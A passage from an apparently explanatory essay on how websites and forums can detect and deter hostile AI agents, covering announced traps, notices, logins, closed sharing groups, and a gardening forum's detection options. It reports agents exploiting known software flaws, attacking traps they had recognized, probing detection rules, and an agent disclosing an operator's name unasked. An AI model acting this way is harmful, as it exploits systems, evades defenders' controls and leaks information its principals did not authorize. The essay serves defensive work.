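The target-selection rule by Xie and colleagues helps explain why. In the earlier example, the machine with the milder vulnerability had a value of about 0.39 to the agent when its score for looking genuine was 0.8. If a notice makes the agent more suspicious and lowers that score to 0.6, the value falls to about 0.18. The other machine's score might drop from 0.55 to 0.45, which is below the agent's cutoff, so the agent would ignore it. The notice protects real machines in this way as well as decoys.

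A defender could post the notice without setting any traps. This takes almost no effort, but it works only as long as attackers keep meeting real traps elsewhere. If every website posted the notice and few had traps, operators would soon tell their agents to ignore it. Some agents may ignore it without being told, since the models in Horizon3.ai's questionnaire marked most traps for attack even when they had recognized them.

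Notices can make traps fairer to legitimate agents. A notice telling visitors to use only the keys they were given might have kept the legitimate agent in Ghifiardi's small test from trying a fake key. It would also make an alarm better evidence of hostility, because the visitor would have used the fake key despite the notice.

### When the reader may be an agent

All these arrangements depend on controlling who reads what, and agents make that harder. The forum software company Discourse (2026) tells its customers that some of a forum's readers are now agents gathering answers for someone else. A site can ask agents not to read a page, or ask AI companies not to train on it, but an operator who wants to get past a defense has good reason to ignore these requests.

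Agents may also know about old, obscure documentation that a defender would expect nobody to look up. According to Willison, the agents on the German wiki clearly knew about a design flaw in the aging software that ran it.

A login is stronger than a request because it keeps the text out of search results and probably out of training data, so an agent is less likely to come across it by accident. An operator can still open an account and read the page. The login also turns away honest people who would have found the page through a search, and it may turn away helpful agents, such as the one a volunteer used to extend the German wiki findings.

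AI agents may also read a closed group's messages and repeat them to outsiders. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want alerts in a format that software can process, because defenders will have to react at machine speed. That means members' agents will handle the alerts. When a Wikipedia editor asked TomWikiAssist about its purpose, it gave the name of its alleged operator, which nobody had requested. A defender's agent with a private detection rule in its memory could similarly reveal that rule in a public bug report.

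### A small forum's choices

Suppose the two moderators of the gardening forum discover that AI agents posting unwanted ads share a combination of five small habits. In one month, the combination identifies 90 of 100 such accounts and wrongly flags one gardener. The moderators want to help other forums without helping the agents' operators.

| Option | What the forum tells, and to whom | What it keeps secret | How it could fail |
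|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule | Everyone: it removes advertising agents, and members can appeal | The five habits | Operators work out the habits by trial and error |
| Delay | Everyone: the habits, once they stop working | The habits until then | Other forums get them too late to block current agents |
| Closed group | Five forums it trusts: the habits | The habits, from everyone else | A partner leaks them, or never installs the rule |
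| Method | Everyone: how to find such habits by comparing known advertisers with longtime members | The habits it found | Small forums have too few known advertisers to compare |
| Announced traps | Everyone: some threads are decoys | Which threads | Gardeners reply to a decoy, or agents ignore the notice |

The forum can combine these approaches. It should start with the hidden rule and hold suspicious posts for review without telling the poster, which slows probing. It can publish the method immediately, because an operator who knows that a forum compares accounts still doesn't know which habits to change. The decoy notice is optional and worth adding only if the moderators have time to maintain some decoys. Replies to a decoy should also go to review, so that a gardener who misses the notice doesn't lose their account.

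For the closed group, the moderators can send each of the five partners only four of the habits, leaving out a different one for each partner. If the agents later drop exactly the four habits one partner knew, that partner's copy probably leaked, and the moderators still have the fifth habit. But a rule with four habits will wrongly flag more people than a rule with all five.

To learn when the rule is becoming less effective, the moderators can read 50 randomly chosen posts a week from accounts the rule didn't flag. If they usually find one advertisement and then start finding ten, the agents have probably changed their habits. The moderators can then look for a new sign and publish the old habits, which other forums can still use to search their archives for accounts that agents left behind.
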